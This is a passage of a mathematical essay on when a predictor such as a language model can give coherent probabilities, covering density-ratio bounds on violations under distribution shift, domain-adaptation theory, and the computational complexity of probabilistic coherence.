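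### Large ratios on few questions

The ratio bound depends entirely on the most over-represented set, so it can fail for mild shifts. Suppose the mean of one normally distributed feature, such as the logarithm of a question's length, rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes. The ratio then has no upper limit, because very long questions were so rare before. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about studies that compare treated and untreated people. For a normally distributed variable, the ratio can be bounded in both directions only if the two distributions are identical.

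The chi-squared divergence averages over the ratios instead of taking the largest:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_D\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

Write $\mu$ for the average violation under $D$ and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. Since $w$ averages 1 under $D$, we can subtract $\mu$ from $V$ without changing anything, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[V]-\mu=\mathbb{E}_D\big[(w-1)(V-\mu)\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

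D'Amour and colleagues prove this for any function of the data. A violation between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so $\sigma^2\le\mu-\mu^2=0.0099$ and $\sigma$ is at most 0.0995. The bound for our example becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[V]\le 0.01+0.0995\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

For the shift in question length, $\chi^2=e^{0.25}-1\approx0.284$, which limits the average violation to 0.063.

*DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's outputs, shows that this inequality is an equality exactly when $w-1$ is proportional to $V-\mu$. This condition holds when the concentrated model's bad sets become five times as likely. Then $\chi^2$ is about 0.162, and the bound is 0.05, the true average. But if we know only that the ratio is at most 5, $\chi^2$ could be as large as 4. The chi-squared bound is then 0.21, so the simpler ratio bound of 0.05 is better.

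Each bound summarises the shift in a single number. If we knew every ratio, we could compute the exact limit, which is the new probability of the 1% of old sets with the highest ratios, since failures there would raise the new failure rate the most. For the shift in length, these are the longest 1% of the old questions. Questions that long make up 3.4% of the new distribution, so the exact limit is 0.034.

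The chi-squared divergence also limits how common a rare group of questions can become. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that a group with probability $p$ before the shift has probability at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p}$ afterwards. With $\chi^2=1$, a one-in-a-million group can grow to at most 0.14% of the questions, about 1,400 times its old share.

A user who knows more about the violations than their average can give a stronger guarantee. The even model has $\sigma=0$, so no shift within the old range of questions changes its average. The earlier argument from excess error also helps, because it limits the expected *square* of the violation. If that expected square is 0.0001, the average is still at most 0.01, and the same inequality limits it to $0.01\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ after a shift. At $\chi^2=1$ this limit is 0.014, compared with 0.11 from the average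 alone. The bound on the square rules out the concentrated model, whose expected square is 0.01.

### One chosen set, and the worst of many

A questioner who always asks the same linked set $S$ puts all of $D'$ on it. That set's share of the old average was $D(S)V(S)$, which can't be more than the whole, so

$$V(S)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[V]}{D(S)}=\frac{0.01}{D(S)}.$$

If the average violation is at most 0.01, a linked set that makes up 5% of the questions can have a violation of at most 0.2. For a set that makes up 1%, the limit is 1, which is the top of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing for sets that rare or rarer. In ordinary language use, hardly any individual linked set has a probability even close to 1%. For a one-in-a-million set, the limit is 10,000, and lowering it to 0.1 would require an average violation of at most 0.0000001.

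The squared bound remains informative for somewhat rarer sets. An expected square of 0.0001 gives $V(S)\le0.01/\sqrt{D(S)}$, which is uninformative only when $D(S)$ is one in 10,000 or less, compared with one in a hundred for the unsquared bound. The same formulas apply to groups of sets, where they are most useful. For a topic that accounts for a fifth of all linked sets, the unsquared bound limits the average violation to 0.05.

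An adversary often can't go straight to the worst set but can search for it. Suppose the adversary draws $N$ sets from $D$, computes the violation on each, and keeps the worst. The largest of $N$ violations is no more than their sum, so its expected value is at most $0.01N$. The exact limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_N)\big]\le 1-0.99^N,$$

and the concentrated model attains it, because the adversary succeeds whenever at least one of the $N$ draws is bad. To see that no other model is worse, let $G(t)$ be the probability that a violation exceeds $t$. The expected maximum is the average of $1-(1-G(t))^N$ over $t$ from 0 to 1. This is a concave function of $G$, and $G$ itself averages 0.01, so Jensen's inequality gives the limit.

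| Sets drawn | Even model, expected worst | Concentrated model, expected worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.993 |

The adversary has an even chance of finding a total failure in the concentrated model within 69 draws, which a program that queries the model automatically can easily make. If the model failed on only one set in a million, the same chance would require about 700,000 draws. Both figures assume blind sampling, and an adversary who uses the model's answers to decide where to look next might need far fewer draws.

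### Compound questions

All of these bounds can fail at once when questions combine familiar statements. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, ten on each of 100 topics. Each linked set in training consists of questions about two statements from the same topic, covering whether each is true, whether both are true, and whether at least one is true. There are 4,500 such pairs, all equally common, and the average violation over them is 0.01.

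A new questioner pairs statements regardless of topic. Each statement appears exactly as often as before, but 99.1% of the 499,500 possible pairs never occurred in training. The density ratio for those pairs is infinite, so the old average does not limit their violations, and the average violation over the new questions could be as high as 0.99.

Something similar happens when researchers filter their test questions, as Paleka and colleagues did when they kept 200 of 2,000 candidate combinations. An average of 0.01 over the 200 would allow an average of up to 0.90 over all 2,000, because the other 1,800 are unconstrained. An average of 0.01 over all 2,000 would guarantee an average of at most 0.10 over the 200, because they are a tenth of the total. Measuring on the broader distribution is therefore safer.

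Small shifts multiply, even when nothing is entirely new. If a question has twenty independent parts and each is 1.2 times likelier than before, the whole question is 38 times likelier. The chi-squared bound also grows quickly. When independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, the bound is 0.063 for one feature and 0.34 for ten. For twenty it exceeds 1, although the exact limit is 0.46. D'Amour and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio can stay bounded as features accumulate only if the average feature adds almost no information about which distribution a case came from. That seems unlikely for long questions written by different people for different purposes.

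An infinite ratio removes the guarantee, but the model may still be coherent on the new combinations. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced a way to test models on such shifts by splitting the data so that single parts are about as frequent in training as in testing, while their combinations differ as much as possible. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) disputes that the difference in combinations measures difficulty. Its experiments kept the test set fixed and added more varied examples to the training set, which increased the measured difference but also gave broader support for the test cases. The distance between distributions therefore does not reliably predict how a particular model will do, even though it determines what we can prove from the average.

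### What learning theory adds

Researchers in domain adaptation study the same problem for accuracy: how well does a classifier trained on one distribution perform on another? The first bound in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, adds a distance to the old error instead of multiplying the error by a ratio. The version for violations is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[V]\le\mathbb{E}_D[V]+\max_B\big|D'(B)-D(B)\big|,$$

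where $B$ ranges over all groups of linked sets. The last term is the total variation distance. This bound tolerates some entirely new questions. If 3% of the new sets never occurred before and the rest are distributed as they were, the average violation is at most 0.04. For the pairs that mix topics, though, the distance is 0.99.

Nobody can estimate this distance from a reasonable amount of data without further assumptions. Even testing whether strings of $n$ bits are uniformly distributed takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, according to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026). For 100 yes-or-no features, that is about a quadrillion samples. For continuous features, no finite number is enough.

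Ben-David and colleagues avoid this by comparing the distributions only on groups that a limited class of classifiers can pick out. A user can estimate this smaller distance by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The better it does, the larger the distance. With $h$ as the classifier whose accuracy is at stake, their main bound is, apart from a term for sampling error,

$$\text{new error}(h)\le\text{old error}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

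Here $d$ is twice the largest change, from the old questions to the new ones, in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the old and new errors of the classifier in the class that makes this sum smallest. The proof compares $h$ with that classifier. Their disagreement rate on the old questions is at most the sum of their old errors, and on the new questions it is at most $d/2$ higher. Adding the best classifier's new error completes the bound.

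Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show why $\lambda$ matters. They alternate old and new cases along a line and label every old case 0 and every new case 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the old cases as of the new ones, so a test based on intervals finds almost no shift. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 is right on every old case and wrong on every new one. The rule linking each case to its label need not have changed, because no case appears in both groups.

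Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, refines the bound by removing $h$'s error on the old questions. For each classifier $f$ in the class, the paper computes how often $h$ disagrees with $f$ on the new questions, minus $f$'s error on the old ones. The largest of these differences plus $\lambda$ bounds $h$'s error on the new questions. A learner can compute the differences without answers to the new questions, so it can minimise them directly. But Stavropoulos notes that nobody can generally estimate $\lambda$ without those answers.

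Unlike the bound on error, the bound on violations has no $\lambda$, because a fixed model's violation on a given linked set is the same under every distribution and can be computed without knowing what is true. The term returns only if we try to infer coherence on the new questions from accuracy on the old ones.

### What a user can check

A user who can sample linked sets from the new questions can give them to the model and compute the violations directly, without transferring the old average. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 independently drawn sets are enough to estimate the new average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This is the kind of restricted comparison that Bun and colleagues show to be feasible, because the only groups that matter are those of the form "violation above $t$".

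Before putting a model to a new use, a user could also test whether the questions themselves have shifted. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that receives old questions with answers and new questions without them, and either outputs a classifier or rejects the new distribution. Any classifier it outputs must, with high probability, have low error on the new questions, up to a multiple of $\lambda$. If the questions have not shifted, the learner must almost always output a classifier. One of the paper's methods compares the averages of features, and of products of up to $k$ features, under the two distributions.

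To detect unusual combinations, a test must compare products of features. In the example with 1,000 statements, each statement was as common as before, so a comparison of single features would miss the shift. A comparison of pairs would detect it, but involves about 500,000 products, and a comparison of triples involves about 166 million. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some classes of functions, every such learner needs time exponential in the number of features, which is more than ordinary learning requires. Passing the test guarantees low error only for the kinds of function the test was designed for, and the places where a language model is incoherent need not follow a simple rule.

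Data can refute a limit on the density ratio but can't confirm one without further assumptions. If the ratio lies between 1/5 and 5, a result of D'Amour and colleagues implies that no classifier can tell old questions from new ones in an equal mix with more than 5/6 (about 83%) accuracy. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would therefore show that the ratio leaves that range, but one that is right 60% of the time wouldn't show that the ratio stays within it, since a better classifier might exist. The rare questions that matter most may also be missing from both samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a related limit for learning. Even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of samples needed grows without bound as the set of possible questions grows.

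A sample of past questions also doesn't show what a questioner will ask after studying the model and changing tactics. The ratio bound still applies, since it holds for every $D'$, including one chosen with full knowledge of the model, but the rules of the exchange then have to limit the ratio. For example, an operator could draw linked sets from $D$ and let the questioner discard up to four fifths of them on average. Whatever the questioner knows, no set becomes more than five times as likely as it was under $D$, so the expected violation stays at or below 0.05.

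## Could an efficient predictor be coherent on every question?

An average bound can't rule out a badly incoherent linked set if the set is rare enough. If a predictor had no violations on any set, it wouldn't matter who picks the questions. A simple, fast predictor can be coherent on every formula built with "and", "or" and "not". Dragonevskiy argues that "any bounded agent, human or machine" can be coherent only up to some level, because checking full coherence is NP-hard. The hardness result is a theorem, but it doesn't imply this limit. Coherence does become harder when questions come with evidence attached or are about arithmetic.

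### Checking a list of judgments

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the probabilities given to a set of logical formulas are coherent. The formulas are built from $n$ basic facts, so there are $2^n$ possible worlds, and the probabilities are coherent if some distribution over those worlds matches all of them. George Boole raised a version of this problem in 1854.

Finger gives an example with three observers of an ant colony. The first says that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves. The second says that at most one-third have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and the last says that at most 15% have mandibles. These claims are coherent because all three can be true at once. If 70% of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles, 5% have mandibles but can't carry leaves, 5% have both traits and 20% have neither, the three shares are 80%,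 30% and 10%.

That proof of coherence needed only four weights. In general, if $k$ judgments are coherent, some distribution over at most $k+1$ worlds reproduces them, by a theorem of Carathéodory about convex bodies. With 300 facts there are about $10^{90}$ worlds, but 50 coherent judgments need at most 51 of them. Anyone given those worlds and their weights can check the sums quickly. Deciding whether judgments are coherent is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

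The problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP. Satisfiability asks whether at least one world makes a formula true, which is the same as asking whether it is coherent to give that formula a probability of 1. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP. They also showed that it remains NP-complete for some kinds of formula whose satisfiability is easy to decide. For example, if neighbouring radio stations must never transmit at the same time, the rule can be satisfied by keeping every station silent, but it can be very hard to tell whether every station could also transmit a given share of the time.

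Incoherence has no short proof of this kind, as far as anyone knows. A Dutch book is a short list of stakes, but someone still has to confirm that it wins in all $2^n$ worlds. The algorithm that Finger describes avoids listing them all. In betting terms, it starts with a few worlds and looks for a bet that wins in each of them. A satisfiability solver then searches for another world in which the bet doesn't win. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds that world to its set and looks for a new bet. If no such world exists, the bet is a Dutch book.

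All of this concerns an auditor who has to judge whether someone else's probabilities are coherent. It can be much easier for a predictor to produce coherent probabilities of its own.

### Coherence plus an open mind

A predictor that is coherent on all formulas probably cannot be fast if it must also give every satisfiable formula a positive probability. A coherent predictor gives every contradictory formula probability 0, so we could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by checking whether its probability is 0. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most researchers believe that P does not equal NP.

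The argument assumes that the predictor gives a positive probability to everything that could happen. Philosophers call this requirement strict coherence or regularity, and it is demanding. With 300 facts, about $10^{90}$ formulas each describe one world completely. Their probabilities sum to 1, so some must be $10^{-90}$ or less. A predictor that rounds to two decimals, or whose answers are off by 0.001, can't distinguish such a number from 0. The argument therefore doesn't apply to predictors that are only nearly coherent, or to those that give 0 to some things that could happen.

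### A predictor that stores worlds

Suppose a predictor stores $N$ worlds, each a complete list of which facts are true. When it gets a formula, it evaluates the formula in each world and answers with the fraction of worlds where the formula is true. If the formula is true in 300 of 1,000 worlds, the answer is 0.3.

These answers are exactly coherent on every linked set because they all come from one distribution, which puts weight $1/N$ on each stored world. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't find a Dutch book. The running time is about $N$ times the length of the formula. So an efficient predictor can be coherent on every propositional question, whether or not P equals NP.

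With $N=1$ the predictor is useless, since it assigns every formula a probability of 0 or 1. With more worlds it can be quite accurate. If we draw 10,000 worlds at random from the distribution the predictor ought to have, its answer for a formula of probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/10{,}000}$, which is at most 0.005.

An efficient predictor can even be accurate on all questions of moderate length at once. If it answers with the fraction of $N$ independently sampled worlds in which a formula is true, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the answer misses the formula's probability by 0.05 or more to $2e^{-0.005N}$. Fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ formulas fit in 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, so at $N=1.4$ million these chances add up to less than 1. Therefore, for any distribution over worlds, some list of 1.4 million worlds gives every formula up to that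 length an answer within 0.05 of its probability.

This predictor does poorly on rare events. A formula with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of holding in none of 10,000 stored worlds, in which case the predictor gives it a probability of 0. This adds almost nothing to the expected squared error, but the log loss is infinite if the event happens. A bettor could also get tickets on the event for free. This isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor can't lose but isn't certain to win.

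### Questions that come with evidence

A questioner can make rare events matter by asking how likely something is if one of them occurs. To answer "how likely is A, given E?", the stored-worlds predictor would keep the worlds in which E holds and report the share in which A also holds. If E holds in none of the stored worlds, the predictor has no worlds from which to compute that share.

Evidence can settle a question without making the answer easy to find, as with the earlier licence plate. Let E be "two whole numbers greater than 1 have the product 7614829", and let A be "the smaller one ends in 1". The factors are 271 and 28099, so A is certain given E, but a predictor has to find a factor to know that. For numbers with thousands of digits, no known algorithm on an ordinary computer can find a factor in a reasonable time.

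No other fast predictor can avoid this problem unless P = NP. For any formula E about $n$ facts, we can ask the predictor how likely the first fact is, given E. If the answer is at least ½, we add the fact to the evidence; otherwise we add its negation. We then ask about the second fact given the enlarged evidence, and so on. After $n$ questions we have a complete world, and we can check whether E holds in it.

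Suppose E is satisfiable and the predictor is never off by ½ or more when the evidence settles the question. If the evidence forces a fact to be true, the answer is above ½, and we add the fact. If the evidence forces it to be false, the answer is below ½, and we add its negation. If the evidence forces neither, adding either one keeps the evidence satisfiable. The final world therefore satisfies E. We would have decided satisfiability with $n$ questions and one check of whether the final world satisfies E.

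So if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time predictor sometimes gives a probability at least ½ away from the correct 0 or 1, even though its evidence E settles the question. A bettor whose bets are called off when E is false would profit by at least ½ whenever E is true. Unlike the argument from positive probabilities, this one still works if the predictor is allowed substantial error.

Dragonevskiy's conclusion therefore holds for predictors that must accept arbitrary evidence, provided that P ≠ NP, but not for predictors that only have to assign probabilities to formulas. Language models are in the first group, since a prompt can contain any puzzle as a premise. However, the proof shows only that bad inputs exist, not how common they are.

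A related problem arises when a predictor must fit its answers to someone else's judgments. Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, study an observer who assigns probabilities to players' actions in a game, knowing that it will end in an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing their own action alone. In their example, Alice's second action occurs only in an equilibrium where Bob plays his third, so an observer who gives Alice's action a probability of ⅓ must give Bob's at least ⅓. For games in which finding an equilibrium is hard, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the limits on a further action's probability to arbitrary precision unless P = NP. The stored-worlds predictor avoids this problem because it never has to fit a new answer to old ones.

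### How hard is satisfiability?

Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of up to three facts or negated facts to be true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. The best known algorithm took about $1.307^n$ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026).

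OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof of the refutation, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

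Both companies' algorithms also count solutions. Dividing the number of worlds in which a formula holds by $2^n$ gives its probability when all worlds are equally likely. These probabilities are exactly coherent and are positive for every satisfiable formula. The refutation therefore gives a strictly coherent predictor for 3-SAT formulas that runs in less than exponential time.

That is still far more than polynomial time, and OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The result also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

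A second result concerns exact probabilities more directly. In November 2026 a Claude model proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the theorem is about the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is computed by picking one number from each row without using a column twice, multiplying them, and adding up the products over all such choices. If each of $m$ workers independently takes each of $m$ jobs with some given probability, the chance that everyone gets exactly one job and every job gets exactly one worker is a simple multiple of the permanent of the table of odds. By the theorem, no polynomial-size circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute that chance from the given probabilities.

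P versus NP remains open. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt by AI agents to settle it, which had produced hundreds of checked lemmas but no answer by 23 November. One proposed proof of P = NP came with computer-checked theorems, but Go Check Yourself found on 5 December that those theorems don't imply P = NP (*GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)*, 2026).

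### Checking a few questions at a time

If full coherence takes too much computation to check, we can settle for local coherence. Dragonevskiy groups bettors by the maximum number of statements, $k$, that they can bet on together. A known rule must link these statements, as with a statement and its negation, or two statements and their conjunction. A bettor limited to $k$ statements can guarantee a profit exactly when the judgments on some permitted set of up to $k$ statements are incoherent. For a fixed $k$, checking every set takes polynomial time, but 1,000 statements have about $1.4\times10^{15}$ subsets of six.

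The polynomial time also depends on knowing the rules, which specify the possible combinations of true and false. For arbitrary formulas, even the first rung is NP-hard, because a probability of 1 for a single formula is coherent only if the formula is satisfiable.

A low rung can miss an incoherence among just three events. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probability ½ each and is certain that any two of them differ, meaning that exactly one of the two occurs. Each pair has a valid joint distribution, the same as for "heads" and "tails" on a fair coin. But no joint distribution covers all three events, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C are the same. At most two of the three "differ" statements can therefore be true in any world. A bettor who sells the model a third of a ticket on each statement, at a price of 1 per full ticket, collects 1 and pays out at most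 ⅔, for an arbitrage profit of at least ⅓.

With longer chains, even higher rungs can fail to detect the contradiction. Arrange 101 events in a ring and give probability 1 to each statement that an event differs from the next. Any 100 of these judgments are coherent together, but all 101 are not, because the number of events is odd. The arbitrage profit is only 1/101, because the nearest coherent judgments lower each of these probabilities by just that amount.

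A contradiction that appears only when many statements are checked together can still be large. For example, we can replace the ring with a large random network that has many links per event, remove a few links to break up the short loops, and, for each remaining link, give probability 1 to the statement that the events at its two ends differ. For any fixed $k$, some such network has no loop of $k$ or fewer links, so any $k$ of the statements are coherent. Yet at most slightly more than half of all the statements can be true together, so a bettor who sells them all in equal amounts makes a profit close to ½. Passing every check on rung $k$ therefore doesn't usefully limit the full violation, however large $k$ is.

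### When the predictor answers about every event

The three events passed the pairwise checks partly because the checks left out other combinations of them. Three facts allow eight worlds, and so 256 events if every set of worlds counts as an event. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability to all 256, and for any two exclusive events its probability for the union is within $\varepsilon$ of the sum of its probabilities for the parts. If it still assigns 1 to all three "differ" statements and to the certain event, it can assign at most $\varepsilon$ to each of the three "same" events. These three events cover every world, and joining them piece by piece gives the certain event a probability of at most $7\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1/7, which means the predictor has an error of at least 1/7 on some pair of exclusive events.

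Kalton and Roberts proved a general theorem of this kind in *Uniformly Exhaustive Submeasures and Nearly Additive Set Functions* (1983). If the answers on a full algebra of events are additive to within $\varepsilon$ on every pair of exclusive events, then some exactly additive measure is within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ of every answer. The multiple doesn't depend on the number of worlds, which is surprising because adding up a million worlds one at a time could accumulate a million errors.

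Their multiple was about 45. *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2017) reduced it to below 13 for a stronger condition that also covers overlapping pairs. An error of $\varepsilon$ on exclusive pairs implies an error of at most $2\varepsilon$ on overlapping pairs, so the multiple for exclusive pairs is below 26. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, every answer is within 0.026 of the additive measure. That measure may be slightly negative on some events, but a further correction of the same order turns it into a probability distribution.

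So checks that involve only three answers at a time are enough if they cover everything. But twenty facts allow about a million worlds and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ events, most of which take around a million bits to describe. The theorem also assumes one answer per event, while a predictor receives formulas, and many formulas describe the same event. Recognising that two formulas are equivalent is as hard as deciding satisfiability.

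### Arithmetic

No predictor that a computer can run, however slow, is coherent on every question about arithmetic. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines coherence relative to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every theorem must have probability 1, every refutable sentence must have probability 0, and probabilities must add up in the usual way. If a program halts, the axioms prove what it outputs, because the record of its steps is a proof. A coherent predictor would therefore have to assign probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts.

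No predictor that always finishes can be coherent on every question. For any such predictor $q$, one can write a program $R$ that contains a copy of $q$ and of its own code. $R$ runs $q$ on the statement "$R$ outputs 0". If $q$'s answer is at least ½, $R$ outputs 1, so the statement is refutable and should have had probability 0. Otherwise $R$ outputs 0, so the statement is a theorem and should have had probability 1. Either way, $q$ is off by at least ½ on a single question, and the arbitrage profit is at least ½.

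This argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. $R$ takes only slightly longer to run than $q$, so a somewhat slower predictor could answer this question correctly, but it would fail on a similar question about itself. Storing worlds doesn't help here, because a world would have to settle every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, and no program can do that.

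The result depends on what counts as a possible world. If logic covers only "and", "or" and "not", then "$R$ outputs 0" is a basic statement that could be true or false, and any probability for it is coherent. Its probability can be incoherent only if we require the predictor's probabilities to be consistent with everything the axioms imply.

A program can still approach coherence by revising its answers forever. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is a weak guarantee, since the program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. They therefore propose a stronger condition, uniform coherence. Suppose a fast algorithm produces an endless series of triples of statements, and the axioms prove that exactly one statement in each triple is true, though not necessarily which one. Uniform coherence requires that the probabilities the program gives to the $n$th triple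 in its $n$th round sum to nearly 1 once $n$ is large, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then.

For example, suppose a computation $f$ returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever on each input. A predictor should learn to give "$f(n)=0$" and "$f(n)=1$" probabilities that sum to at most about 1 before it has had time to run $f(n)$. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that achieves this. It draws random programs, treats their outputs as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps the claims that are consistent with the axioms and with the claims it has already kept. Their condition limits how many rounds pass before the probabilities reflect a pattern, but a single round may take exponential time or longer.

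## Are the questions that force incoherence rare or typical?

If P ≠ NP, every fast predictor that accepts arbitrary evidence sometimes fails badly on a question that the evidence settles, but such questions might be rare. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP makes them common, which is a problem in average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs. For some mathematical functions, though, a program that is right on most inputs can be turned into one that is right on all of them.

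### Easy on average

Average-case complexity, a theory Leonid Levin founded in 1986, pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that if "fast on average" means having a polynomial expected running time, whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, where it takes $2^n$. The exception has probability $2^{-n}$, so it adds only one step to the average. On a machine that needs the square of that number of steps, the exception takes $2^{2n}$ steps and adds $2^n$ to the average, so the algorithm is no longer fast. Using the median avoids this problem, but an algorithm with a good median could still take exponential time on 30% of inputs.

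Levin's definition instead limits the chance of a long run. An algorithm is fast on average if, for some polynomial $p$ and some $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\Pr[\text{more than } t \text{ steps}]\le \frac{p(n)}{t^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Very long runs are acceptable if they are correspondingly rare, and squaring the running time only halves $\varepsilon$.

Levin compared problems using reductions that limit the density ratio. A reduction quickly translates inputs of the first problem into inputs of the second with the same answer, and each translated input's probability may exceed its probability under the second problem's own distribution by at most a polynomial factor. An algorithm that fails on a small share of the second problem's inputs therefore fails on at most a polynomial multiple of that share of the translated inputs. Some problems are complete under these reductions, meaning that if one of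 them is easy on random inputs, every NP problem is easy on average for every distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time.

The theory needs some such restriction on distributions. Suppose we give each string a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If an algorithm errs on some input of length $n$, then the first such input has a very short description, "the first input of length $n$ on which this algorithm errs". Its probability among inputs of length $n$ is therefore more than $1/n^3$ for large $n$. An algorithm with an error rate below $1/n^3$ thus makes no mistakes on long inputs, so average-case and worst-case difficulty coincide under this distribution, which no program can sample from exactly.

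### Wrong answers and refusals

Levin's definition is equivalent to one in which the algorithm may output "don't know". For any $\delta$ we choose, the algorithm always runs in time polynomial in $n/\delta$, never gives a wrong answer, and outputs "don't know" on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan call such algorithms errorless. A weaker kind of algorithm, a heuristic, may give wrong answers on a share $\delta$ of inputs without warning. Tossing a coin whenever an errorless algorithm outputs "don't know" turns it into a heuristic that errs on about $\delta/2$ of inputs. There is no known general method for turning a heuristic into an errorless algorithm.

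Suppose the evidence settles every question from some source, and two predictors each fail on 1% of those questions. The first is a heuristic, so it posts a price on every question, and an adversary who finds the bad 1% can bet against those prices. The second is errorless and posts no price when it fails. Its other answers are all true, so they are coherent together no matter who picks the questions. An adversary can only make it refuse more often, and if the density ratio between the adversary's questions and the source's is at most 5, it would refuse at most 5% of the time.

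This protection disappears if the predictor reports ½ instead of "don't know". Suppose the evidence rules out two mutually exclusive events A and B. The predictor recognises that "A or B" is false and gives it probability 0, but it can't decide either event on its own, so it gives each ½. A bettor sells a third of a ticket on each event and buys a third of a ticket on "A or B" for nothing. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps the ⅓ from the sales. A language model that must answer every question with a number is a heuristic in this sense.

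### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, all still consistent with what researchers can prove. The table gives their consequences for fast predictors on questions that the evidence settles.

| World | What is true there | Typical questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | A predictor can be right on all | A predictor can be right on all |
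| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | For any given source, some predictor is right on nearly all | Every predictor fails on some |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but no one-way functions exist | For some sources, every predictor often fails | A questioner can pose hard questions, but not along with their answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | As in Pessiland | A questioner can pose hard questions and know the answers |
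| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | As in Pessiland | As in Minicrypt |

In Heuristica, how well a predictor does depends on whether the predictor or the source of questions is chosen first. For any given source, some fast predictor does well, but for any given predictor, some efficient source produces questions on which it often errs. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved the latter, assuming that NP problems are hard in the worst case. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recounts their result.

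A simple version of the argument uses the predictor to find its own failures. The search procedure described earlier looks for a world that satisfies a formula by querying the predictor about one fact at a time. If P ≠ NP, this procedure fails on infinitely many satisfiable formulas. For a length $n$ at which it fails, we can write a formula $F$ stating that the procedure fails on some satisfiable formula of length $n$. A world that satisfies $F$ lists such a formula, a world that satisfies that formula, and the steps of the failed search, so $F$ has length polynomial in $n$.

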